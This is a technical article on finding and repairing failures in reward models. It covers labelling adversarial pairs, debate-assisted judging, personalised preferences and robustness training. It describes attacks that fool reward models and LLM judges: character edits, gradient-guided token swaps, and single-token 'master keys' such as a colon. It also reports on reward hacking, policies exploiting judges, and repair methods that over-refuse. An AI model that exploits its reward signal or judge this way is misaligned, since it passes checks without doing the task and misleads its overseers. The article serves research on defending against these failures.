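Adv-RM assumes the adversary's response is worse and always labels it as rejected. Bukharin and colleagues had people check 50 of its attacks on Nemotron 340B, and the judges confirmed about 79%. As an illustration, if the same share held for 1,000 pairs labelled by assumption, about 210 labels would be unconfirmed, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 320. This isn't an error rate, because the judges could also rate two responses as similar in quality, so some of the unconfirmed pairs might be ties. Bukharin and colleagues didn't test how mislabelled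 pairs affect a reward model.

Suppose each of the 1,000 pairs compares an unusual response with an ordinary one, the original data contains no unusual responses, and people would prefer the unusual response in 210 pairs. With assumed labels, the ordinary response wins every pair, so the model can keep reducing its Bradley–Terry loss by lowering the scores of all unusual responses, and the penalty grows until training stops. With correct labels, the best single penalty for all unusual responses is log(790/210), or about 1.3 points. The model can then reduce its loss further only by learning what separates the 210 good responses from the 790 bad ones. Assumed labels remove that incentive, so a correct proof might lose points just because its method is unfamiliar.

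### When the answer is plain

Some searches produce pairs whose assumed labels hardly need checking. For example, people and judge models both confirmed nearly all the attacks on the Skywork reward model, such as responses that only repeated the prompt. In these cases, the assumed label is about as reliable as one from a person or a judge model, and it requires no further labeling.

Before adding a batch, developers should still have people check a random sample of its labels, without telling them which response the adversary wrote. Finding no wrong labels in a sample of 50 pairs is fairly weak evidence, because this would happen about 5% of the time even if 5.8% of the batch's labels were wrong, or 58 in 1,000 pairs. To rule out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence, people would have to check about 300 pairs and find no wrong labels.

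The right label for a pair can also seem obvious when it isn't. The garbled refusal that REFORM produced is harder to read than the original answers but safer, so the label depends on whether readability or safety takes priority. Developers should assume a label only when one response is obviously worse in some way and no better in any other.

### When people need time

A recommendation for a savings account may look fine until the rater reads the account's terms and finds a withdrawal fee that the recommendation doesn't mention. People can correctly judge a pair of responses that includes one like this, but they need time to check the details.

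Using a language model as the judge is cheaper than using people, but it can miss real failures or report false ones. Llama 405B missed most of the failures that people saw in the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model. DeepSeek-R1 reported too many failures on a different attack, which swapped words for synonyms to fool the Skywork model. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of those attacks, while people confirmed 20% and Llama 405B confirmed 2%. Training on DeepSeek-R1's labels would probably have taught the reward model to penalise many harmless changes of wording.

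Two judges can confirm similar shares of attacks and still disagree about many of them. People confirmed 79% of the attacks on Nemotron 340B, and DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 76% of them, but two judges with those rates could give the same verdict on as few as 55% of the pairs. Developers therefore need to compare verdicts pair by pair to measure agreement.

A reasonable procedure is to use the judge model to decide which pairs need human labels. If it confirms the assumed label with the responses in both orders, developers accept the label and have people audit a random sample. Two people judge each of the other pairs separately, and a third judges it if they disagree. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the final label is right about 90% of the time, and each pair takes about 2.3 judgments on average. The errors won't be independent if a response misleads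 everyone in the same way, and an adversary tends to find such responses.

### When judges are fooled or can't check

Suppose a response confidently but wrongly states that two medicines are safe to take together. A rater without medical training can't spot the error, and extra time may not help.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of using AI to help people judge whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true. Of the 68 participants, half had mainstream views about the disease and half had sceptical ones. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for a randomly chosen side. In others, two AI systems debated the claim. Both the adviser and the debaters had reference sources, and participants could question them.

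Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of the judges who had started with the right answer were still right at the end.

The 60% average combines two very different results. With the reported groups combined, judges were right in 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth and in 37% when it argued for the falsehood. At those rates, an adviser that picked the right side 70% of the time would have led judges to the right answer as often as the debate did. A single critic is therefore useful when developers have good reason to trust it, but they rarely know how reliable a critic is inside a coverage gap. Debate has the advantage that one side always argues for the right answer, if either answer is right.

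*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) found a similar pattern with less familiar material. Non-experts judged statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. A debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again produced no gain.

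The improvement is real, but labels that are wrong 42% of the time are poor training data. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones. It reached 75% when they kept only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of verdicts met that threshold. At that rate, 1,000 judgments would yield 276 labels, about 69 of them wrong. Letting the human judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy.

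Debate had mixed results with language-model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some given false beliefs, became less accurate when they had to reach a consensus.

The larger models were more accurate before the debate than the people were after it. The comparison is unfair to the people, since the researchers made sure many of them started out wrong, and the questions concerned established facts that could have been in the models' training data. A strong model is probably a better source of labels for such facts than a non-expert with help. The experiment gives no reason to trust the model on cases its training doesn't cover.

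Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work found that debate helped when the debaters could read a source that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. For the medicines, developers could give both debaters the prescribing information and ask each to quote the passage it relies on. The judges should record an opinion before reading the debate and vote separately afterwards. To measure how often the judges are fooled, developers can also mix in pairs with known answers, for example by deleting a warning from a correct response. If the judges do little better than chance on those pairs, an expert should label the remaining pairs, or developers should leave them out of the training data.

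This takes time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so one person would need around 183 hours to judge 1,000 pairs.

Debate can also be part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a judge decides. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model, rather than people, supplies the judgments. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF. They also cite an experiment in which the debaters learned to exploit a weak judge.

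### When people disagree

The single answer that all these procedures look for may not exist. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* gives the example of a question on which 60% of raters prefer a direct answer and 40% prefer one with caveats. A majority label would discard the minority's preference. Keeping every vote gives a score gap of log(60/40), or about 0.41, but policy training can still exaggerate the majority's preference. Under the formula for the best policy, a policy that initially gives each answer half the time would end up giving the direct answer 60% of the time with β at 1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.1.

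Developers should find out why raters disagree before treating such a split as a difference in preferences. Two raters may differ about the savings account because one missed the withdrawal fee. If they agree once both have seen the fee, the disagreement was about facts. If one still prefers the account because she won't need the money for years, each answer is right for the rater who gave it. The training data should then keep both votes and record whatever might explain the difference, such as how soon each rater expects to need the money.

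A reward model trained on many people's choices may not represent them equally. Elle (2025) tested this on seven open reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives*. Each model scored every possible answer to a survey question. Elle converted the scores to percentages and compared them with the answers different groups of people had given, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

How well a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On one dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to favour the same groups. On US opinion surveys, their rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67, and the best match was with people from the South with less formal education. Part of this may come from the method, because a model whose scores barely differ produces nearly equal percentages, which will match any evenly divided group. Elle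 also collected most of the data in 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

Elle then tried adding a description of the target group to the prompt. This had very little effect, and most models matched the group better without it. When a group's judgments are missing from the data, describing the group in a prompt evidently doesn't replace collecting them.

The 2026 paper on personalised preferences argues for going further and learning what each person wants. It says that an averaged reward model serves an "average user" who may not exist, and that a personalised one could serve minorities better without making the majority worse off. It cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks that depend on the user.

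The paper also answers several objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Separate models for billions of users would cost too much and need too much data | Small add-ons to a shared model are cheap, and a few examples per user can be enough |
| Shared standards make systems accountable | Safety and accuracy can stay the same for everyone |
| A system that knows a user well can manipulate that user | Averaged systems also manipulate, by imposing the majority's norms |
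| Preferences change with mood and context | Some are stable, and better models can track the others |

The reply about data is least convincing for rare cases. A few examples can show that a user likes short answers, but not how that user would weigh a concealed risk. If developers divide 1,000 judgments evenly among ten groups, the standard errors within each group are about three times as large as for the whole set, so personalisation can produce several coverage gaps where there was one before.

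The reply about manipulation doesn't fully answer the objection either, since pushing everyone towards the same style is different from exploiting one person's fears. The paper treats manipulation, filter bubbles and locking people into their current values as serious risks. Its better reply is to limit what may vary between users. Tone, length and technical depth can follow the user. Sensitive topics and questions of value need transparency and user control. Facts and protection from harm must be the same for everyone. In the savings account case, every user should hear about the withdrawal fee, but the length of the explanation can depend on the user.

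### When nobody has a settled view

On some questions, people have no firm preference, even with all the facts and time to think. In one invented test case, a user asks a chatbot to put a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust into Gen-Z slang and emojis so that friends will relate to it. A real request like this would leave many people unsure how the chatbot should respond.

Developers often try to settle such questions in advance by writing a model specification, a document that sets out principles and examples of good behaviour. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues searched for cases where these documents fail. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, then had language models write requests that force a choice between the two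 values in each pair. This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios.

Twelve leading models then answered every request. A language model rated each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these ratings across models, using whichever of the two values had the larger deviation. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

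The researchers checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, was also among the five models being checked. The judges found problems with all five answers in 1.1% of random scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If five quite different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. In one such case, the instruction to assume good intentions favoured helping the user, while the safety rules favoured refusing.

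A specification can also accept too much. When a user asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused and the judges passed every answer. Some refusals suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, and others offered no alternative. A reward model has to rank these refusals, but the specification didn't settle which were better.

The three judges themselves agreed on an average of 72% of verdicts. That sounds better than it is. They found problems in about 40% of answers, so judges guessing independently at that rate would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

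kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

In the Holocaust example, the chatbot declined and suggested sharing the original account. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the refusal, citing a rule that lets the assistant push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to it because another rule lets users transform material they own. Both readings are defensible, so a majority verdict would produce a label without resolving the question.

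Disagreement among models is only an indirect sign that a question is open. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the public, and some of the disagreement came from models that wrongly refused harmless requests. A search for disagreement alone can also miss conflicts with the specification when the models agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification, models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion and carry out a comparable request from a tobacco company.

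For an unsettled case, developers should keep the pair out of the training data and write down which principles conflict. Whoever is responsible for the specification can then decide several variants of the case together, such as one where the account is the user's own or one meant for a school, and add the reasoning to the specification. If new judges who read the revised specification independently reach the same verdicts, developers can add the pairs and be reasonably confident that the labels follow a rule.

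### Extrapolating, weighting or asking

No specification covers every future case, so a system needs a way to handle values that nobody has yet worked out. One approach is to extrapolate a single answer. The primer *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines this as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. The method is meant to solve model splintering, in which the features or concepts a system relies on shift as the world changes.

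*Reward splintering for AI design* explains that labels such as "happiness" mostly describe bundles of correlated features, and that the trouble starts when these come apart. Financial advice offers a simple example. Suppose that in every training case, good advice both warns the user of a danger and prevents harm, while bad advice does neither. The following formula fits those cases for any value of a:

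score = a × (warns the user) + (1 − a) × (prevents harm)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Later, the system manages the account itself and can avoid the danger without telling the user. Doing so scores 1 − a, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who values warnings only because they prevent harm would set a to 0, and someone who mainly wants people to make their own decisions would set it to 1.

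The case for extrapolating is that somebody or something must eventually choose a value. *Concept extrapolation key posts* argues that training data is always insufficient, so key concepts have to extend beyond it. The result is hard to check because both values of *a* fit everything people have said so far. Adding the chosen answer to the training data would make the reward model confident without any new evidence.

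Another approach is to keep several answers and weight them. With equal weight on a = 0 and a = 1, the silent option has an average score of 0.5. If the system can instead avoid the danger and tell the user, that option scores 1 under both values, so nobody needs to decide which value is right. If the only alternative scores 0.4 under both, the average favours the silent option, but a cautious rule that compares lowest scores favours the alternative. Weighting therefore shows when the uncertainty matters, but someone still has to choose the weights and the decision rule. The answers must also use the same scale, because scores from 0 to 100 would otherwise dominate the average when combined with scores from 0 to 1.

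The system can also defer to people. This overlaps with extrapolation, since *Reward splintering for AI design* proposes that an AI use human feedback as needed and extend values further only where people can no longer give useful feedback. The two positions differ mainly over what to do at that point. Someone who favours deferring would have the system wait until people have thought about the question, which keeps the decision with them but may cause a long delay. Pressing people for a quick choice avoids the delay, but if they have no settled view, the label may depend mostly on how the question was asked.

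For training data, the most defensible approach is probably to keep several candidate answers until people decide, and to use extrapolation to suggest answers for them to consider. Until then, the policy can choose options that score well under every candidate, or ask the user. It won't learn to ask unless the reward model scores questions highly, and training on user data may have the opposite effect, as it did when Han and colleagues' heart-trained policies asked fewer follow-up questions. Developers who want a policy to defer to users therefore need comparisons in which asking is the better response.

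## Retraining, and how far a repair spreads

After labelling the difficult cases, developers have to retrain the reward model to rank them correctly. Fixing only those cases achieves little, because a search finds only a small sample of the failures in a gap. The repair also has to spread to similar cases that the search missed, without disrupting rankings that were already correct.

### What to add to the loss

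The simplest method keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and changes only the data. Each new pair adds the usual term, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and developers train a new model from scratch on the old and new pairs together, as Bukharin and colleagues did. Fine-tuning the existing model on only the new pairs takes less compute, but nothing in the loss preserves the old rankings. That is probably why the accuracy of Pathmanathan and Huang's reward model on ordinary pairs fell almost to chance when they fine-tuned it this way. If training from scratch takes too much compute, fine-tuning on a mixture of old and new pairs seems safer.

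Other methods add a term that depends on an altered version of a response. Here r is the score of the original and r′ the score of the altered version.

| Method | Added term | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for outscoring the original | w × max(0, r′ − r)² | Altering a response doesn't raise its score |
| Perturbed word representations | The ordinary loss, computed again after a shift δ of length at most ε | Small shifts don't change the ranking |
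| Equal scores for paraphrases | w × (r′ − r)² | Rewording a response doesn't change its score |

The weight w, or the size ε, sets the strength of the training. Suppose a response scores 1.0 and w is 0.5. If the altered version scores 1.6, the outscoring penalty and the paraphrase term both equal 0.5 × 0.6², or 0.18. If it scores 0.4, the paraphrase term is still 0.18 but the outscoring penalty is zero. Because the outscoring penalty is one-sided, it suits changes that make a response worse, such as typing errors, where a lower score is reasonable.

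Perturbing word representations means shifting embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into before processing them further. The training program calculates which small shift would increase the loss most, applies it, and trains the model on the result as well. This is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD). The shifted embeddings don't correspond to any real text, so nobody can label them, and developers have to assume that the better response is still better after a small shift.

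The other two terms also rest on assumptions about labels. Adding a random encyclopedia sentence to financial advice shouldn't raise its score, but adding "this account charges a withdrawal fee" might well justify a higher one. If developers penalised every inserted sentence that raised a score, they could train the model to ignore the warnings it already undervalues.

Developers can also edit a reward model without retraining it. The last layer of a typical reward model multiplies a list of internal numbers, h, by a fixed list of weights, v, and adds up the products to get the score. *HARVE* (2026) compares good responses with versions that exploit the reward model, finds the directions in h that separate them, and removes those directions from the weights:

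v′ = v − UUᵀv

The columns of U are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The paper tests eight reward models on 1,203 pairs covering 13 patterns of reward hacking, and reports that the edit improved robustness more than fine-tuning did while preserving general capability. But a direction may also carry useful information. If padding and real detail share a direction, removing it makes the reward model less sensitive to both.

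### Training on one failure family and testing on others

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin measured how far such repairs spread. They trained several versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model, most against a single family of failures, and attacked every version in four ways.

Three of the four attacks repeatedly alter a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words. Gradient-guided swaps, from a method called HotFlip, use the reward model's gradients to estimate which token replacement would raise the score most. Language-model swaps replace words with others that a second language model rates as plausible in context. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises at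 all.

The researchers used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen and three rejected responses, which gave them 300 rejected responses to alter. They kept only prompts whose responses all the models ranked correctly before the attack. The table shows attack success rates at medium training strength (lower is better) and average accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks.

| Trained against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences | Ordinary accuracy |
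|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% | 63.3% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% | 63.0% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% | 63.2% |
| Perturbed representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% | 63.3% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 62.9% |

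Combined training used everything except paraphrases, which had done too little on their own. It cut the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, and of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%. The success rate of language-model swaps fell only from 99.3% to 97.0% (from 298 responses to 291).

None of the versions was trained on language-model swaps, so that column shows how the combined model handles an attack family it hasn't seen. A developer who tested only the other three attacks would have reported a much better repair. The repair did carry over somewhat between related families. Training against gradient-guided swaps lowered the success rate of simple edits by about 20 points, but training against simple edits lowered that of gradient-guided swaps by only 7. Neither did much against inserted sentences.

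Stronger training sometimes spread the repair further. At high strength, training against gradient-guided swaps alone reduced success rates to 30.3% for simple edits, 42.0% for gradient-guided swaps and 89.7% for language-model swaps, with an ordinary accuracy of 62.8%. All three success rates are lower than those of the combined model in the table, so strengthening one kind of training can also broaden a repair, and combining several kinds isn't clearly better. But perturbing representations at high strength raised the success rate of inserted sentences to 4.01%, above the rate with no extra training.

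The figures for language-model swaps may overstate the remaining problem, because nobody rechecked the labels after the edits. In one published example, a harmful guide outscored a refusal after 195 swaps, but the edited guide ended with a garbled statement that such content was illegal. A clear refusal should still score higher, but the edited guide was no longer the response that people had rejected.

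Ordinary training data can also make a reward model harder to fool. Tamber and colleagues attacked three public reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as the researchers knew, without adversarial training. Against the 3-billion-parameter model, simple edits succeeded 57.3% of the time and language-model swaps 89.7%, both lower than against the combined model. But against the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models, simple edits succeeded 84–86% of the time and language-model swaps 94–95%. More data and greater size evidently don't guarantee robustness, and it is unclear why the 3-billion-parameter model did so much better.

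### Search budgets and the number of edits

The success rates are high partly because the search is large. At each of up to 512 steps, the program tries 256 altered versions of a response and keeps the best 16, so it can test about 131,000 versions in total. Suppose, as a simplification, that each version has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the reward model. A search of 8,192 versions would then succeed 56% of the time, and a search of 131,000 would almost always succeed. If training halved that chance, the small search would succeed only 34% of the time, but the large one would still succeed 99.9% of the time.

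Tamber and colleagues showed the effect with a retriever, a model that finds documents for a search query, before and after training against simple edits:

| Search | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8,192 versions | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to about 131,000 versions | 99.7% | 78.0% |

The repair looks nearly complete under the small search, but the large search shows that a persistent attacker can still find most of the failures. Which result matters more depends on how strongly the policy will be optimized against the reward model, which developers rarely know in advance.

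Counting edits helps because the count can keep rising after the success rate has stopped changing. For the combined reward model, the average number of edits rose from 98 to 276 for simple edits, from 94 to 272 for gradient-guided swaps, and from 49 to 83 for language-model swaps. These averages count a failed attack as 512 edits. Without the failed attacks, the averages still rise from about 68 to 135 for simple edits and from about 45 to 70 for language-model swaps. So training made the attack family left out of training harder to exploit, even though the attack still nearly always worked. Testing requires a lot of compute, though. Attacking one model with gradient-guided swaps took about 24 hours on an H100 GPU, compared with roughly 36 GPU-hours to train the combined model.

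The combined reward model improved policy training only slightly. Tamber and colleagues trained one 8-billion-parameter policy with an ordinary reward model and another with a combined model at medium strength, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare their answers to 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two penalties for moving away from the starting policy, the policy trained with the combined model won 46.3% of comparisons, lost 42.6% and tied the rest. With the stronger penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. On a scale from −2 to 2, its average advantage was 0.07 with the weaker penalty and 0.10 with the stronger. Both differences are statistically significant, but the policy trained with the ordinary reward model had already gained 0.29 and 0.21, respectively, over the starting policy, so most of the benefit over a single pass through the prompts came from policy training itself.

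### Paraphrases and untrained changes

The benefit of training on paraphrases spread much further in an earlier experiment. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made 28 kinds of change to pairs of responses from RewardBench, such as adding typos or quotation marks and renaming variables. These changes should not affect which response is better. In the mathematics pairs, every correct solution put its answer in a box and every wrong one put it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, a leading reward model's accuracy dropped from above 95% to 73%.

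They then trained a reward model to predict human ratings, with an added term that keeps the scores of a response and its paraphrase close together:

loss = (r − s)² + α(r − r′)²

Here s is the human rating and α was 10. As a comparison, they treated each paraphrase as one more rated response, which gives the loss (r − s)² + (r′ − s)². Suppose the rating is 3, the response scores 2.6 and its paraphrase scores 3.4. The comparison loss is 0.32, because both scores are near the rating, while the loss with the added term is 6.56. The added term pushes the two scores together even when both are close to the rating. Training with the added term also gave smaller drops in accuracy than the comparison method on all four parts of the benchmark.

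The next table compares a conventional reward model with the one trained to give paraphrases equal scores. In each cell, the conventional model comes first.

| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on changed pairs | Points lost to paraphrases | Points lost to other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
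| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The loss from changes the model was not trained on fell in every category, and by about half in the two chat categories. Oddly, the loss from paraphrases barely changed on Chat Hard and rose slightly on Reasoning. This may be because the added term makes the model less sensitive to wording in general, instead of teaching it to recognise paraphrases. Wu and colleagues trained only on open-ended conversations, so the improvement on code and mathematics is a further sign that the repair spreads.

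Two differences could explain why paraphrases did so little for Tamber and colleagues. First, the changes in reWordBench are fixed in advance, whereas their attacks keep searching until something works, so a model can improve on reWordBench and still be easy to fool with a searched attack. Second, their paraphrase training may have been weaker. They chose its strength partly by the loss on ordinary held-out pairs, which led to weights of about 0.0005 to 0.002 for reward models, while Wu and colleagues used a weight of 10. These weights aren't directly comparable because the scores are on different scales, but the gap is wide enough that stronger paraphrase training is worth testing against searched attacks.

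Wu and colleagues also used their reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. Llama-3-70B, used as a judge, preferred that pick to the conventional reward model's in up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B had also generated the training paraphrases, so a different judge or a panel of people would give more independent evidence.

### Unrelated responses and causal pairs

*RRM* (2024) targets context-free artifacts, which are features that raise a response's score whatever the prompt, such as length or polished formatting. It adds training pairs that use random responses from other prompts. A long, polished essay about gardening can then lose to a plain answer to a question about savings accounts, so the reward model can't succeed by scoring polish alone. The paper reports better accuracy and policies.

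These pairs help little when both responses are relevant, because the padded answer and the concise one both address the question. That may be why RRM did worse than REFORM in Pathmanathan and Huang's robustness tests. *RRM* suggests that later work could match artifacts when constructing pairs, for example by giving both responses the same length.

Crome, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), adds two kinds of pair. Causal pairs differ in a quality that should affect the ranking, such as accuracy, and neutral pairs differ only in something that shouldn't, such as tone. One way to train on a neutral pair is to treat it as a tie:

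loss = −½ log σ(r − r′) − ½ log σ(r′ − r)

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training on neutral pairs alone could make a reward model insensitive to real improvements, which the causal pairs are meant to prevent. The paper compares Crome with RRM and a conventional reward model on reWordBench. Every change in reWordBench should leave the ranking as it was, so the comparison is a useful test of the neutral pairs but provides little evidence about whether the causal pairs made the model more sensitive to quality.

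### A judge that accepts a colon

Some reward models are language models that read an answer and write a verdict. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested such judges with ten "master keys", minimal responses that contain no solution. GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone, such as a single colon, as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. According to the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), this happens mainly because the judge tends to solve the question itself instead of evaluating the response, and larger models do this more. The survey adds that a policy can learn to exploit this during training and end up writing little more than the opening words of a solution.

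The repaired judges, called Master-RMs, accepted the master keys close to 0% of the time. But all ten keys are nearly empty responses, so this result doesn't show that the judges have stopped solving the question themselves. They could still do so when they read a full-length answer with a wrong step in the middle.

The paper also measures how often the repaired judges agree with people and with GPT-4o on ordinary answers. Agreement with people is the better check, since GPT-4o had the fault that the repair was meant to remove. The survey describes another weakness worth testing for after such a repair. Inserting separator characters into words changes how the judge splits them into tokens and makes it worse at recognising harmful content.

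### Repairing policies against several tests at once

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives more evidence on what makes a repair spread, although it concerns policies and not reward models. AI agents searched for ways to retrain small language models, with each search targeting one of ten failures, such as deception, flattery or obeying instructions hidden in a document. In each round, the agents proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received scores on three to five benchmarks.

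For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises narrow repairs. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42.5% but the geometric mean is 20%. If it closes none of the gap on any one benchmark, its score is zero.

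For each failure, the researchers withheld from the agents one benchmark, which had to test the same mechanism in new material. The benchmark for power-seeking used text-adventure games that the agents hadn't used, the one for unsupported claims used a different dataset, and the one for hidden instructions used a setting where the model uses tools. For all ten failures, the method that scored best in the search also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark.

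The researchers then used the withheld scores to choose among the leading methods, so those scores were no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. They also tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents new scenarios over several turns and another rates the worst behaviour. The repaired models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. All of these tests concern one mechanism. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and their tests were not designed to show whether repairing one would help with the other.

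Training against a single benchmark gave a much narrower repair. One group of agents closed 70.9% of the gap on a benchmark for hidden instructions, but widened it by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0% on a third. In a larger experiment, three groups each targeted one benchmark of harmful requests. The typical best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on the group's own benchmark, while the winning methods changed scores on the unseen benchmarks by no more than 0.03 on average. Some methods succeeded mainly by refusing more. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed.

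The winning repair for deception guarded against this kind of overcorrection. A model that learns to resist misleading text in a prompt might learn to ignore any added text, including a harmless request for a particular format. The agents therefore trained the model on matched prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The model had to correct the false statement and continue normally from the true one. This is similar to combining causal and neutral pairs. Developers could do the same for a reward model, for example by adding a true warning to one answer and an irrelevant sentence to another.

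Anthropic reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the automated researchers, because the human researchers couldn't revise their methods after seeing results, and the 85% figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. For closing coverage gaps, the more useful finding is that using varied tests during training produced repairs that also worked in new settings. This finding applies to failures that already have several benchmarks, and a newly discovered gap in a reward model usually doesn't have them.

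### Signs of a narrow repair

The clearest sign that a repair hasn't spread is a large improvement on one family of failures while a related family stays the same or gets worse. Tamber and colleagues found this in a reranker, a model that orders search results. Training against inserted sentences cut the success rate of that attack from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of simple edits rose from 94.2% to 96.2%, and that of gradient-guided swaps from 97.9% to 100%. The average over all the attacks would still have improved, so developers need to look at each family separately.

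A loss of ordinary accuracy is easier to overlook, especially if developers measure robustness by how far accuracy drops when the inputs are changed. A reward model that guesses at random has no drop. On the safety pairs in reWordBench, the model trained on paraphrases lost 5.8 points of accuracy after the changes, and the conventional model lost 9.2. But the first model started 5.7 points lower and ranked fewer of the changed pairs correctly, so its smaller drop was not an improvement.

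A check for lost accuracy can also be too coarse. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general capability, but their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and every winning method still passed the check. A reward model could lose as much accuracy on one kind of request without a visible change in its overall accuracy.

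Retraining is most likely to make the model lose accuracy on cases that resemble the repaired failure but have the opposite label. To check for this after training against inserted sentences, developers could add a true and relevant warning to some financial advice. If the warning used to raise the score and now leaves it unchanged, the repair has taught the model to ignore a difference that people care about.

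## Testing whether a gap has been closed

Developers can test a repaired reward model in four steps, each requiring more resources than the last. They should also run each test on the original model, because a test that the original passes gives no evidence about the repair.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New cases from the repaired family | The repair covers more than the training examples | Other families of failure |
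| Families kept out of training | The repair spreads to other known kinds of failure | Kinds that nobody has thought of |
| A fresh adversary | This search, with this budget, finds few failures or none | Other searches and larger budgets |
| Training a policy | True quality rises over the tested range of optimisation | Errors in the measure of true quality |

### New cases from the repaired family

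If a reward model used to overlook missing fees in financial advice, the repaired model should correctly rank new pairs of responses that test for this flaw, with products and fees that weren't in the training data. A model can pass by memorising cases if developers put reworded copies of them in both the training and test sets.

If the true failure rate is p, a model gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

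bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

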